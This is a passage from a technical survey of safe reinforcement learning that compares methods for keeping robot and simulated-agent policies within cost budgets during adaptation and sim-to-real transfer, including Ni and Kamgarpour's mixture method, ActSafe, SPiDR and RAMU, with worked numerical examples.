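Li and colleagues tested ISDAC on the half-cheetah, the simulated runner that Zhang and colleagues also used. In one benchmark, the runner had to run either forwards or backwards with a speed limit of 6. Running faster earned more reward, even above the limit. In the other, it had to match a target speed between 0 and 3 with a limit of 1.5, so about half of the targets were above the limit. This second benchmark had 100 training tasks and 30 new test tasks.

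The paper compares ISDAC with PEARL, which ignores safety, and with a version of PEARL that has a cost budget. PEARL earned high rewards but often broke the limit. Adding the budget reduced the violations, but not to near zero. ISDAC kept them near zero in both benchmarks and earned competitive rewards. It performed about as well as PEARL when the target speed was below the limit, but gave up reward to stay safe when the target was above it. The results come from three random seeds, and the paper presents them as plots without exact figures.

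In both benchmarks, though, $z$ affected only the reward. The runner's body and the speed limit stayed the same in every task, so an agent with no belief about the task could have learned to stay below 1.5. The experiments therefore support the safety network and the backup policy, but they barely test the main idea, that the same state can be safe or dangerous depending on the belief. A version of the brake test, or Zhang and colleagues' disabled joints, would test that idea better. Li and colleagues also left out the gradient-based safe methods because they couldn't get satisfactory performance from them within the same number of interactions.

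Other safety methods also infer the environment from its history. *Context-aware Safe Reinforcement Learning For Non-stationary Environments* (Chen, Liu and Zhu, 2021) uses a latent-variable model to infer how the environment behaves while disturbances change it. *MESA* (2021) learns a safety network from recordings made under different dynamics. Before the agent starts learning in the target environment, it adapts the network with a small dataset that someone has to collect there safely. *Safe In-context Reinforcement Learning* (Moeini, Kwon and Bozkurt, 2025) trains an agent to adapt from its interaction history alone under a cost budget, again without changing its weights.

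### Mixing a safe policy with a better one

Ni and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Constrained Meta Reinforcement Learning with Provable Test-Time Safety*, prove a safety guarantee for the whole adaptation period. Their agent keeps a list of environments that the target might resemble, rather than a belief, and removes those that turn out not to fit.

In simulation, the method samples many environments and keeps a smaller set that covers nearly all of them. An environment is covered if it lies within a distance $\varepsilon$ of one in the set, where the distance is the largest difference in rewards, costs, starting states or transition probabilities. For each environment in the set, the method learns a nearly optimal policy. It also learns one safe policy that stays within the cost budget, with some margin, in every environment. For each environment in the set, it then records the expected reward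 and cost of both that environment's own policy and the safe policy.

In the target environment the agent proceeds as follows:

1. It picks the candidate policy with the highest predicted reward, but starts by running only the safe policy.
2. It compares the average reward and cost of its runs with the predictions for that candidate's environment. If either is too far off, it crosses the candidate out and picks the next one.
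3. If the predictions hold up for long enough, it gives the candidate more weight in a mixture with the safe policy, and goes back to checking.

The safe policy earns different amounts of reward in different environments, so the agent can begin ruling out candidates from its first runs, before it tries anything risky.

The weight has to respect the budget. Suppose the safe policy stays 0.2 below the budget on average, while the candidate would exceed it by 0.3 in the target. With weight $\alpha$ on the candidate, the mixture is safe on average if

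$$(1-\alpha) \times 0.2 - \alpha \times 0.3 \ge 0, \qquad \text{so} \quad \alpha \le 0.4 .$$

In practice the agent doesn't know that the figure is 0.3. It starts with a weight small enough for almost any candidate, roughly

$$\alpha_1 \approx \frac{m}{m + 2/(1-\gamma)} ,$$

where $m$ is the safe policy's margin and $\gamma$ is the discount on later rewards and costs. With a margin of 0.2 and $\gamma = 0.9$, this is about 1%. Leaving out small corrections for $\varepsilon$, each later increase multiplies the odds of running the candidate by 1.5, so the weight passes one half after 12 more increases and eventually gets close to 1.

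At the start of each episode, the agent draws one of the two policies at random and follows it to the end. The expected cost is then exactly the weighted average of the two policies' costs. If the agent drew a new policy at every step, it could reach states that neither policy would reach alone, and the expected cost would no longer equal that average.

But this also means that the constraint holds on average over the draw, not in every run. Suppose the budget is an expected cost of 1 per turn, and the expected cost is 0.8 for the safe policy and 1.3 for the candidate. Giving the candidate a weight of 0.4 brings the mixture's expected cost to 1, but in four episodes out of ten the car follows the over-budget policy for the whole episode. That is acceptable if the cost represents tyre wear, but if it represents hitting a pedestrian, the designer needs one of the stricter meanings of safety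 from the start of this report, which mixing doesn't provide.

### What the guarantee costs

Ni and Kamgarpour prove that, with high probability, every policy the agent runs meets the budget. To find a policy within about $\varepsilon$ of the best, the agent needs a number of samples from the target of order

$$\frac{C(\mathcal D)}{\varepsilon^{2}\, \xi^{2}\, (1-\gamma)^{5}} ,$$

leaving out logarithmic factors. $C(\mathcal D)$ is the number of environments needed to cover nearly all of the training distribution $\mathcal D$, and $\xi$ is the margin by which some single policy can satisfy the constraint everywhere. $C(\mathcal D)$ itself grows as $\varepsilon$ or $\xi$ shrinks, because the cover has to be finer. With one hidden variable, such as width, halving either of them multiplies the number of samples by about eight.

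The best known model-based method without a training phase has the square of the number of states times the number of actions in place of $C(\mathcal D)$. Training therefore helps most when there are many states and the environments are few or closely clustered. If many hidden variables are spread evenly over their ranges, $C(\mathcal D)$ becomes very large, and Ni and Kamgarpour acknowledge that training then offers little benefit.

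They also prove a matching lower bound. For some families of environments, every method needs at least this many samples, up to logarithmic factors, even if it is free to try any action in any state of the target. Another algorithm could still be faster on easier families, but none could improve on the bound for all of them.

The proof requires long waits. Before each increase in the weight, the agent must wait until the statistical error in its averages is below a quarter of the mixture's predicted margin. With a margin of 0.2, $\gamma = 0.9$, ten million planned episodes and $\delta = 0.001$, the first wait is about two million episodes. With a margin ten times larger, it would be about 20,000.

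Training also requires many simulated environments. The guarantee holds with a probability of at least $1 - 26\delta - 9\delta \ln C(\mathcal D)$. If $C(\mathcal D)$ is 100, a $\delta$ of 0.01 gives only about 33%, while 0.001 gives about 93%. But with $\delta = 0.001$, the method begins by sampling about 48 million simulated environments, far more than the counting bounds earlier in this report needed to limit a failure rate to 1%. Constants in such proofs are usually loose, so a designer would probably sample fewer environments, but the proof would then no longer guarantee the result.

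Ni and Kamgarpour's experiment is much smaller. An agent crosses a seven-by-seven grid to reach a goal, and two of the columns contain unsafe cells. The hidden variable is how often the agent moves in a random direction. When random moves are rare, the best route is a short cut between the two unsafe columns, and when they are common, it is around the edge of the grid. The safe policy was easy to find here because any policy that is safe when random moves are most frequent is also safe when they are less frequent.

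On ten test environments, the new method lost about half as much reward while learning as the best of three other methods, all of which started from the same safe policy. Like the new method, one of the three transferred knowledge from training, while the other two learned only in the target. All four stayed within the budget, so the experiment is evidence that mixing speeds up learning, but it provides little evidence about whether mixing is safer than the alternatives.

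### Looking for information where it is safe

The agent learns something about the target by running a safe policy, but it learns much more from some safe policies than from others. In *ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024), the agent chooses the most informative one.

ActSafe learns a dynamics model of the target that gives both a prediction and an uncertainty, $\sigma(s,a)$, which shrinks where the agent has data. All dynamics close enough to the prediction, relative to this uncertainty, count as plausible. For the first phase of learning, the agent solves

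$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \lVert\sigma(s_t,a_t)\rVert\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \max_{f\ \text{plausible}} J_c(\pi, f) \le d ,$$

where $J_c(\pi,f)$ is the expected cost of policy $\pi$ if the true dynamics are $f$. It looks for the policy that passes through the most uncertain situations, among those that would meet the budget even under the worst plausible dynamics. As the data narrow the range of plausible dynamics, more policies qualify. After a set number of episodes the agent switches to maximising reward, under the same pessimistic constraint.

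A braking car shows how the set of safe policies can grow. Suppose the car must be able to stop within 30 metres, and the friction between its tyres and the road could be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8. At a friction of 0.2, it can stop in time from 10.8 metres per second (39 km/h), so every policy that keeps to that speed or below is safe. Braking from the highest permitted speed also reveals the most about friction, because the possible stopping distances range from 7.5 to 30 metres, compared with 1.6 to 6.4 metres at 5 metres per second. If the measurements narrow the friction to between 0.5 and 0.6, the maximum safe speed rises to 17.1 metres per second (62 km/h).

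The method works less well for a car's width if width makes no difference until a wheel touches the edge, as may be the case in the corner task. The agent then learns nothing that would let it cut the corner more closely, however long it explores.

As and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every episode meets the cost budget and the agent eventually finds a nearly optimal policy among those it can safely reach. They assume that the dynamics satisfy a technical smoothness condition, that the designer knows a limit on how irregular they are, and that the agent starts with at least one safe policy. The bound on the number of exploration episodes grows with at least the sixth power of the episode length, so doubling the length multiplies the bound by at least 64.

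The ActSafe experiments on small pendulum and cart-pole tasks used Gaussian processes, a type of model with well-understood uncertainty estimates. ActSafe incurred no safety cost while exploring for ten episodes. The same method without pessimism incurred costs, as did OPAX, an exploration method that ignores safety. The comparison with the non-pessimistic version is good evidence for the pessimistic constraint, because removing it was the only change. However, ActSafe ended with a lower reward than the others.

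For tasks where a robot sees through a camera, As and colleagues replaced the Gaussian process with an ensemble of networks, and the worst plausible cost with the predicted cost plus a penalty for disagreement among the networks. The proof doesn't cover this version. It also needs 200,000 initial steps of data collection, about 4% of the total, during which they did not penalise unsafe behaviour. After that, it exceeded the budget much less than the other methods but earned slightly less reward than the best of them.

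Both versions draw a new prediction from the model at every step of an imagined run, as in the TS1 variant of PETS. Because the target's dynamics are fixed, redrawing at every step can make the predicted spread of outcomes too narrow over many steps, as in the earlier example of the robot on carpet or tile.

In one experiment, an agent practised for 300,000 steps in a simulated environment, then moved to another with a different motor gearing or floor damping. Without both the pessimism and the optimiser that As and colleagues chose for keeping within constraints, it didn't always move safely. Pessimism sometimes reduced the reward. Because the agent had practised in only one environment, it had no experience of how gearing or damping might vary.

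Safety limits can speed up exploration. On a cart-pole task with rare rewards, ActSafe learned to swing the pole up after 1 million exploration steps, while OPAX needed 1.25 million. According to As and colleagues, ActSafe was faster because it had a smaller area to explore, which happened to include the states with rewards. If the best states lay outside the safe area, the limit would presumably slow the agent down or keep it from finding them.

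### What each method guarantees during adaptation

Earlier work on safe meta-reinforcement learning gave weaker guarantees about safety during adaptation. Khattar, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *A CMDP-within-online framework for Meta-Safe Reinforcement Learning*, bound the constraint violations averaged over a series of tasks, so a serious violation in any one task is still possible when the average is small. Cho and Sun (2024), in *Constrained Meta-Reinforcement Learning for Adaptable Safety Guarantee*, extended constrained policy optimization, an existing method for cost budgets, to fast adaptation. According to Ni and Kamgarpour, Cho and Sun guarantee that the adapted policy meets the constraints but do not address the safety of the exploration that leads to it.

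Xu and Zhu (2025), in *Efficient Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, require every intermediate policy to be safe. They train an initial policy that meets the budget in all training tasks, then adapt it in steps. With a single cost, each step has the form

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(a \mid s) \;\propto\; \exp\!\Big( f(s,a) + \tfrac{1}{\eta}\big(A_r(s,a) - u\, A_c(s,a)\big) \Big) .$$

Here $f$ represents the old policy, and $A_r$ and $A_c$ measure how much more reward and cost an action leads to than the old policy would on average. The step makes an action more likely if it leads to more reward and less likely if it leads to more cost. The number $u$ sets how much weight cost gets, and $\eta$ keeps the new policy close to the old one. Adaptation is quick because the formula gives the new policy directly. *Efficient Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning* reports up to 70% faster training and 50% faster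 testing than other methods.

The designer can trade safety against reward. If the initial policy must meet the budget strictly, Xu and Zhu guarantee that the adapted policy does too, but they compare its reward only with that of the best policy under a tighter budget. If the initial policy may exceed the budget slightly, they compare the adapted policy's reward with the true optimum, but the adapted policy may also exceed the budget. The formula also needs accurate values of $A_r$ and $A_c$ for the new task. Ni and Kamgarpour point out that the safety guarantee assumes the test task is known, but an agent in an unfamiliar environment doesn't know its task.

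| Method | Guarantee during adaptation | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Khattar and colleagues | Violations bounded on average across tasks | A series of related tasks |
| Cho and Sun | Adapted policy meets the budget, exploration not covered | Test task resembles the training tasks |
| Xu and Zhu | Every adapted policy meets the budget | Initial policy safe in all tasks, test task known |
| Ni and Kamgarpour | Every policy meets the budget, with high probability | One policy safe in all environments, target from the training distribution |
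| As and colleagues | Every policy meets the budget, with high probability | At least one safe policy at the start, reliable uncertainty estimates |
| Li and colleagues | Exact probability of staying safe in theory, no guarantee for the networks | Target from the training distribution, exact belief |

### If the target is not on the list

Bayesian updating can't add an environment that the agent's belief leaves out, and it can make the agent confident in the wrong one. In the braking example, the agent considers grip, where the car slips in 10% of tests, and ice, where it slips in 90%. If the road is actually covered in wet leaves, the car slips in 30% of gentle tests but will slide off the bend at speed. After ten tests with three slips, grip is 6,561 times as likely as ice, so the agent's belief in grip is above 99.9% and it calculates a safety value of almost 1 for driving fast. More tests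 would make the agent even more certain, because Bayes' rule compares grip with ice without checking whether either fits the data well.

Ni and Kamgarpour's method does make an absolute comparison, checking each candidate's predictions against the observed reward and cost. In an unfamiliar environment, it may therefore eventually eliminate every candidate. The theorem rules this out for covered targets, and the published algorithm has no step for handling it. A sensible response would be for the agent to stop or call for help. Returning to the safe policy may not be enough, since its guarantee also covers only environments like those in training. Ni and Kamgarpour list shifts beyond those environments as future work.

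### If no policy is safe everywhere

Both the mixture method and Xu and Zhu's method need a single policy that is safe in every environment. Ni and Kamgarpour give the example of a driving policy that avoids all collisions in every task. This requirement may be reasonable when driving slowly is always an option. In the lorry example, however, the car must go fast if the road has grip and slowly if it is icy, so a policy based only on the car's current state has no action at the bend that is safe in both conditions.

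A policy with memory could solve this by testing the brakes on the straight and acting on the result, which would make it safe on both roads. The mixture method as published uses policies without memory, so the designer would have to add the test result to the state. Li and colleagues' exact formulation does this automatically because the belief retains the result.

The assumption also gets harder to meet as training becomes more varied. Adding wider cars to the simulator makes it more likely that the real car is covered, but a policy that is safe for all of them has a smaller safety margin, and adaptation then needs many more samples. If the simulator includes one car too wide for the road, no policy is safe for every car, and the method can't start even if the real car is narrow.

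ActSafe needs a safe policy only for the target environment, and suggests obtaining it from a simulator or recorded demonstrations. If the policy comes from a simulator, someone still has to show that it will be safe on its first run in the target, before the agent has any data to correct it.

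## Training for safety on first contact

A robot deployed with fixed weights has no initial period of cautious learning about its surroundings. Like a starting policy for ActSafe, it has to be safe on its first run. All of its safety has to come from training in simulation, so the designer has to choose which simulators to use and what constraint to train under.

### What an average constraint lets through

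The usual approach is domain randomization, which means training in many simulators whose physical parameters the designer draws at random. *ZEST* (2026), which trains robots in athletic skills, is a typical example. It varies the friction of the floor and slightly varies the masses of the robot's links, adds noise to the observations, and shoves the robot at random moments. To make this a safety method, the designer can add a cost budget $d$ that applies to the average over simulators:

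$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim\mu}\big[J_\xi(\pi)\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim\mu}\big[C_\xi(\pi)\big] \le d .$$

Here $\xi$ stands for the parameters of one simulator, $\mu$ is the distribution they come from, and $J_\xi(\pi)$ and $C_\xi(\pi)$ are the expected reward and cost of policy $\pi$ in that simulator.

Suppose a policy has a cost of 0 in nine simulators and 30 in the tenth. Its average cost is 3, so it passes with a budget of 5. But if the target environment behaves like the tenth simulator, the cost there is 30, six times the budget. Adding more simulators in the same proportions doesn't help, because the average stays at 3. To keep the cost in the tenth simulator to at most 5 by limiting only the average, the designer would have to cut the budget to 0.5, or to 0.05 if only one simulator in a hundred were dangerous.

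Besides the problem with averaging, training can pick an unsafe policy even when all the simulators agree and are nearly right. *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025), which has the same first author as ActSafe, constructs such a case. In a version with numbers filled in, a robot makes one choice and then stays forever in one of two states. One state gives a reward and incurs a cost at every step, and the other does neither. In every simulator, action 1 leads to the costly state 60% of the time and action 2 does so 50% of the time. In reality the figures are 70% and 60%. With a discount of 0.9, the costly state adds up to a total cost of 9, and the budget is 5.4. Training picks action 1 because it earns more reward and its expected cost in simulation is $0.6 \times 9 = 5.4$, just within budget. In reality its expected cost is 6.3, and only action 2 meets the budget.

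Randomizing more widely does not reliably fix this, and no width of range is right in general. On a simulated race car, As and colleagues widened the range of a throttle parameter from 0.4–0.6 to 0.1–0.9, and plain domain randomization still produced unsafe policies. *ZEST* also warns that too much variability can make a policy overly conservative or overly aggressive. Hamed, Naik and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints*, find that the effect of domain randomization depends on the task, the algorithm, the training coverage and how researchers evaluate the result.

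### A limit on the real cost

SPiDR keeps domain randomization but charges the agent extra for going where the simulators may be wrong. It rests on a lemma about the real expected cost, $C_*(\pi)$:

$$C_*(\pi) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim\mu}\big[C_\xi(\pi)\big] \;+\; \mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim\mu}\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)}\Big[\frac{\gamma L_C}{1-\gamma}\, D_W(p_\xi, p_*)(s,a)\Big].$$

The first term on the right is the average cost in simulation, which plain domain randomization already limits. The second term measures how far the simulators' dynamics $p_\xi$ are from the real dynamics $p_*$.

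$D_W(p_\xi, p_*)(s,a)$ is the Wasserstein distance between the simulated and real next states after action $a$ in state $s$, which is the smallest average distance the simulated outcomes would have to move to match the real ones. If the simulator always puts the car at 1.0 and the real car always ends up at 1.2, the distance is 0.2. The constant $L_C$ is the most the expected future cost can change per unit of distance between states, and it is large near a ledge, where a small shift decides whether the robot falls. The inner average is over the states and actions the policy encounters in simulation, so a policy can lower this term by avoiding badly modelled states. The factor $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, where $\gamma$ is the discount on later costs, appears because the simulator can be wrong again at every step.

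With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $L_C = 1$, an average mismatch of 0.01 adds 0.99 to the limit. A designer with a budget of 5 would then need a simulated cost of at most 4.01. A mismatch of 0.05 adds 4.95, nearly the whole budget, because small errors per step accumulate over long horizons.

The lemma suggests adding the mismatch to the cost during training. SPiDR's ideal version takes the worst simulator at each state and action:

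$$\tilde c(s,a) = c(s,a) + \frac{\gamma L_C}{1-\gamma}\,\max_{\xi} D_W(p_\xi, p_*)(s,a) .$$

As and colleagues prove that a policy trained to keep the average of this penalised cost within $d$ also keeps the real cost within $d$. This follows from the lemma, which shows that the penalised cost in simulation is at least as high as the real cost for every policy. In the example with ten simulators, the real cost is 30 and the simulated average is 3, so the mismatch term must be at least 27. The penalised cost is therefore at least 30, and the policy exceeds the budget.

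The theorem assumes that expected future costs change smoothly with the state, that the mismatch is finite, and that some policy can meet the penalised budget. If no policy can, the designer needs a better simulator or a method that learns safely in the target environment.

### What the program computes

Nobody can calculate the penalty in the theorem, because it depends on the real dynamics. The program uses $\lambda v(s,a)$ instead, where $v$ measures how much randomized simulators disagree about the next state:

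$$v(s,a) = \sum_{j} \mathrm{Var}\big(s'_{1,j}, \ldots, s'_{n,j}\big).$$

Each of $n$ simulators predicts a next state from the same $s$ and $a$. Component $j$ of simulator $i$'s prediction, such as the car's speed, is $s'_{i,j}$. The designer sets the weight $\lambda$. Suppose four simulators predict positions of 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1 and speeds of 2.0, 2.0, 2.2 and 2.2. The variances are 0.005 and 0.01, so $v = 0.015$, and with $\lambda = 45$ the step incurs an extra penalty of 0.675.

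Training then goes as follows:

1. The program draws a batch of simulators, and for each of them a further group of $n$.
2. In each simulator of the batch, the policy chooses an action and the simulator produces the next state.
3. The group of $n$ simulators predicts the next state from the same starting point, and the program computes $v$ from their predictions.
4. The program records the step with $\lambda v$ added to its cost. The run continues in its original simulator, so one set of parameters applies from start to finish.
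5. Any standard algorithm for cost budgets trains the policy on these records.

SPiDR differs from ordinary domain randomization only in the cost it records, so it is easy to add to existing training code. One of the algorithms that As and colleagues use, CRPO, maximises reward while the estimated cost is within budget and otherwise reduces cost. Another penalises cost and increases the penalty while the policy is over budget. Their policies have no memory, so they can't, for example, test the brakes and then act on the result, but As and colleagues note that the approach extends to policies with memory.

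The quantity $v$ is a rough stand-in for the mismatch. It is a total variance, so it includes randomness within each simulator as well as disagreement between them. It sums the variances of positions, angles and speeds, so the choice of units affects which of them dominates. It also shrinks with the square of the disagreement, so if the simulators' predictions move twice as close together, $v$ falls to a quarter, even if the distance to reality has only halved.

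The designer has to choose $\lambda$ to make up for all this. As and colleagues recommend measuring the typical size of $v$ in simulation and choosing a range of $\lambda$ that makes the penalty about as large as the ordinary cost. The designer then deploys the policy with the largest $\lambda$ and lowers it step by step until the real cost is close to the budget. The later steps use data from the target, and a designer who can run real trials could also use them to check the policy directly. Safety on first contact requires a high enough starting value, which the designer has to judge from how well the simulator usually matches reality.

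### When every simulator makes the same mistake

Disagreement between simulators can't reveal an error they all share. Suppose the designer randomizes a car's mass but gives every simulated road a friction of 0.8. With the tyres at the limit of their grip, stopping distance doesn't depend on mass, so every simulator predicts that a car travelling at 39 km/h will stop in about 7.5 metres, and $v$ is zero. On a real road with a friction of 0.2, the car needs 30 metres. The simulators are dangerously wrong, but the penalty is zero whatever the value of $\lambda$.

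In the robot's choice between two actions, $v$ is positive only because each action's outcome is random. When the two final states are one unit apart, $v$ is 0.24 for the dangerous action and 0.25 for the safe one, so the robot is penalized slightly more for the action it should take.

In their appendix, As and colleagues state the conditions under which $v$ does limit the mismatch. With high probability,

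$$\max_\xi D_W(p_\xi, p_*)(s,a) \;\le\; k_1 v(s,a) + k_2\varepsilon + \sqrt{k_3/n} + k_4/n .$$

Here $k_1$ to $k_4$ are constants, apart from logarithmic factors in $n$. The number $\varepsilon$ is an upper bound on the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the real dynamics from the mixture of all the simulators, and on the divergence of each simulator from that mixture. A finite $\varepsilon$ rules out the braking example, where the real outcome has zero probability in every simulator. The paper also assumes that the set of possible states is bounded and that the sampled next states always have some minimum spread, which the braking example violates too. The designer can check the spread in simulation, but not how close the real dynamics are to the mixture.

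Adding simulators shrinks the last two terms but not $k_2\varepsilon$. A large enough $\lambda$ could cover that term too, because the assumed minimum spread keeps $v$ above a fixed level, but working out how large requires knowing $\varepsilon$. The bound is also very loose at practical sizes. It depends on the number of states, and with 1,000 states, eight simulators and 95% confidence, the constants in the proof make the square-root term more than thirty times the width of the whole state space, even though no mismatch can be larger than that width. The bound explains why disagreement might be informative, but it doesn't certify the policies that As and colleagues ran. The evidence for those policies comes from the experiments.

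### A race car and a walking robot

As and colleagues trained policies in simulation with five random seeds and tested them on two real machines. They ran five trials per policy on a remote-controlled race car and ten per policy on a Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot. The car had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles or leaving its arena, and its cost was higher for hitting an obstacle at speed than for touching one slowly. The Go1 had to follow commands to walk and turn. Its cost was the number of time steps in which any joint entered the outer quarter of its range, where the legs can collide and make the robot fall.

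SPiDR stayed within the budget on both machines. Plain domain randomization met the budget in simulation but exceeded it by a wide margin in reality, which is consistent with the lemma. On the car, it also earned less reward than SPiDR because it often overshot the goal, while SPiDR drove more slowly and did not. On the Go1, the two methods lost a similar amount of reward when moved from simulation to reality. Repeating the Go1 experiment with PPO as the learning algorithm again gave a safe policy with SPiDR and an unsafe one without it.

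The car experiment also tested a simpler fix, training with a tighter budget and no penalty. This reduced the real cost, but not enough, even with a training budget of zero. A tighter budget acts like a uniform penalty across all states, so it can make the agent needlessly cautious where the simulators are accurate. The result is weaker evidence against tightening than it seems, because with a budget of zero the training algorithm failed to find a policy that met the constraint even in simulation.

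These results are encouraging for a method that changes so little, but As and colleagues tested it on few machines and plot the costs without giving exact figures. They also tried several values of $\lambda$ on the machines themselves. The first deployment is the real test of safety on first contact, and according to the paper, a large enough initial value makes that deployment safe.

### Six simulated tasks

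The simulated experiments allowed a more controlled test. In five of the six tasks, the target varied some parameters that had been fixed in training. In the cart-pole swing-up task, for example, training randomized the motor's gearing but always used the same pole, while the target poles were longer or shorter. In the sixth task, a simulated version of the race car, the training simulators left out the forces between tyres and ground, while the target included them. SPiDR met the budget in all six tasks, and neither plain domain randomization nor training in a single simulator met it in any.

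A map of $v$ for the cart and pole suggests why disagreement about gearing protects against an unfamiliar pole. When the motor is pushing, the simulators' predictions differ most with the pole near upright, where small differences grow quickly, and they differ more when the motor pushes harder. A wrong pole length probably matters most in the same situations. The penalty can therefore guard against an error that the designer never thought of, as long as the error shows up where the randomized parameters also make a difference, which isn't the case in the braking example.

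As and colleagues also compared the penalty with the actual gap between simulated and target cost. On average, the penalty was larger than the gap in all six tasks, although only barely for a walking humanoid. This is good evidence that $v$ was an adequate stand-in on these tasks, with the values of $\lambda$ they used.

They varied the ensemble size $n$ from 1 to 128 on three of the tasks. With $n = 1$ there are no other simulators to compare, so $v$ is zero and the method reduces to plain domain randomization. With 8 or more simulators, SPiDR kept within the budget on all three tasks, and larger ensembles had little effect on reward. This is roughly what the formula predicts. If the variance is calculated by dividing by $n$, as in the proof, its expected value is 50% of the full spread with two simulators, 88% with eight and 99% with 128. With up to 32 simulators, training took only slightly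 longer than plain domain randomization. For a cart-pole policy that learned from camera images, SPiDR raised the training time from about 30 minutes to 33.

### Optimising against the worst environment

Instead of averaging and adding a penalty, the designer can require the policy to meet its budget in every environment in a set $\mathcal{P}$. This is robust constrained reinforcement learning:

$$\max_\pi\ \min_{P\in\mathcal P} J_r(\pi, P) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \max_{P\in\mathcal P} J_c(\pi, P) \le d ,$$

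where $J_r$ and $J_c$ are expected reward and cost under dynamics $P$. The policy that costs 30 in one simulator out of ten fails at once, because its worst cost is 30 and the average doesn't count.

The set usually contains all dynamics within some distance of a single simulator, called the nominal model. To keep the calculation manageable, most methods also let the worst case vary independently for each state and action, an assumption called rectangularity. The set then includes a road that is icy whenever the car drives fast and dry whenever it drives slowly. Real roads aren't like that, so the policy may be more cautious than it needs to be. But without such an assumption, finding the worst case is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm does it efficiently in general.

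In an ordinary constrained problem, an algorithm can subtract a weighted cost from the reward and adjust the weight until the best policy just meets the cost limit. In the robust problem, there may be no weight that gives the right answer, because the worst environment for reward may differ from the worst for cost, and both change with the policy. *Near-Optimal Policy Identification in Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Epigraph Form* (2024) avoids this problem with EpiRC-PGS, a method that guesses the best achievable value, searches for a policy that reaches it within the cost limit, and then refines the guess.

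Ganguly, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Policy Optimization in Robust Constrained MDPs with Iteration Complexity Guarantees*, remove the guessing. Their method, RNPG, treats the task as a loss to minimise and works on a single quantity:

$$\min_\pi\ \max\Big\{ \frac{J_0(\pi)}{\kappa},\ J_c(\pi) - d \Big\} .$$

Here $J_0$ is the worst-case loss on the task, $J_c$ is now the worst-case cost, and $\kappa$ is a large constant. The algorithm reduces cost when the policy is far enough over budget that the second term is larger, and otherwise works on the task. If $\kappa = 50$ and the task loss is 40, the first term is 0.8, so the algorithm switches to the task while the policy is still almost 0.8 over budget. In their proof, Ganguly and colleagues add a safety margin to the second term so that the algorithm keeps reducing cost until the policy is inside the budget.

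They prove that RNPG finds a policy that meets the budget in every environment in the set and is within $\epsilon$ of the best, after a number of steps proportional to $1/\epsilon^2$. The earlier method, EpiRC-PGS, needed about $1/\epsilon^4$ steps and allowed a small violation of the budget. Halving $\epsilon$ therefore multiplies the number of steps by four for RNPG and by about sixteen for EpiRC-PGS. The proof requires that the best policy meet the budget by a known margin and that a routine evaluate the worst case accurately.

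It also requires that $\gamma P(s'\mid s,a) \le \beta P_0(s'\mid s,a)$ for some $\beta$ below 1, where $P_0$ is the nominal model. With $\gamma = 0.99$, no next state can be more than about 1% likelier in the real environment than in the simulator, which would exclude most of the differences between environments in this report. Ganguly and colleagues did not enforce this condition in their experiments, and the method still performed well, but the proof doesn't apply unless the condition holds.

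Other recent theoretical papers make similar trade-offs. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) allows more general sets of environments but assumes that the worst-case value is available and that states and actions are finite. *Provably Efficient Sample Complexity for Robust CMDP* (2025) computes worst cases backwards from the final time step and allows some slack for sampling error.

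### A softer worst case

RAMU, which stands for risk-averse model uncertainty, gives up the strict worst case in return for speed. Queeney and Benosman (2023), in *Risk-Averse Model Uncertainty for Distributionally Robust Safe Reinforcement Learning*, train the agent in one environment and vary its recorded experience. If the agent moved from $s$ to $s'$, the method also considers next states of the form

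$$\tilde s' = s + (s' - s)(1 + x) ,$$

with a new random $x$ for each component, between −0.2 and 0.2 in their experiments. A step of 1.0 metre thus becomes anything from 0.8 to 1.2 metres.

For every recorded step, the method draws five such variations, estimates the future cost after each, and sorts them from worst to best. It then takes a weighted average in which the worst gets about 46% of the weight and the others about 23%, 15%, 10% and 6%. If the five estimates are 9, 6, 5, 4 and 1, the ordinary average is 5, which is within a budget of 6, but the weighted average is about 6.8, which exceeds it. The method averages reward estimates in the same way, giving the lowest the most weight. Queeney and Benosman prove that this is equivalent to planning for the worst reweighting of the varied environments, so the program never has to search for a worst case.

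The guarantee covers only what the variations can produce. If the training car never skids sideways, its sideways movement is zero, and varying it by 20% leaves it at zero. RAMU can therefore miss the kind of error that SPiDR's penalty also fails to handle.

Queeney and Benosman tested their policies on five simulated tasks in which a physical property, such as pole length, differed from its value in training. Reward and cost in the table are relative to ordinary safe reinforcement learning in the same test environments.

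| Training method | Policies within budget | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safe RL, one environment | 51% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| RAMU with ordinary averages | 74% | 1.05 | 0.67 |
| RAMU, pessimistic | 80% | 1.08 | 0.51 |
| Domain randomization of the tested property | 76% | 1.14 | 0.72 |
| Domain randomization of another property | 55% | 1.02 | 1.02 |
| Training against an adversary | 82% | 1.05 | 0.48 |

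Most of RAMU's improvement came from varying the training experience, which raised the share of safe policies from 51% to 74%. Pessimism added another 6 points. Domain randomization did well when the designer varied the right property but was otherwise little better than ordinary training. The adversary controlled 5% of the actions during training and chose them to raise the cost, which is harmless in a simulator but not on a real machine.

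*Optimal Transport Perturbations for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Robustness Guarantees* (2023) uses a stricter method than RAMU, planning for the worst transitions. This method stayed safe in 87% of test environments, compared with 80% for RAMU, but earned slightly lower reward.

As and colleagues also compared SPiDR with RAMU. In simulation, the two performed comparably on the four tasks from the benchmark suite that RAMU had used, but SPiDR did much better on the race car. With RAMU, the real Go1 followed the commands in 12 ± 4.8% of trials and fell in the rest, while with SPiDR it completed every trial. This difference is weak evidence about which kind of pessimism is better, because RAMU was run with its default settings and trained in a single environment. As and colleagues think the lack of domain randomization was the main reason the robot fell. They note that the two methods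 could be combined, but they did not test this.

### The price of robustness

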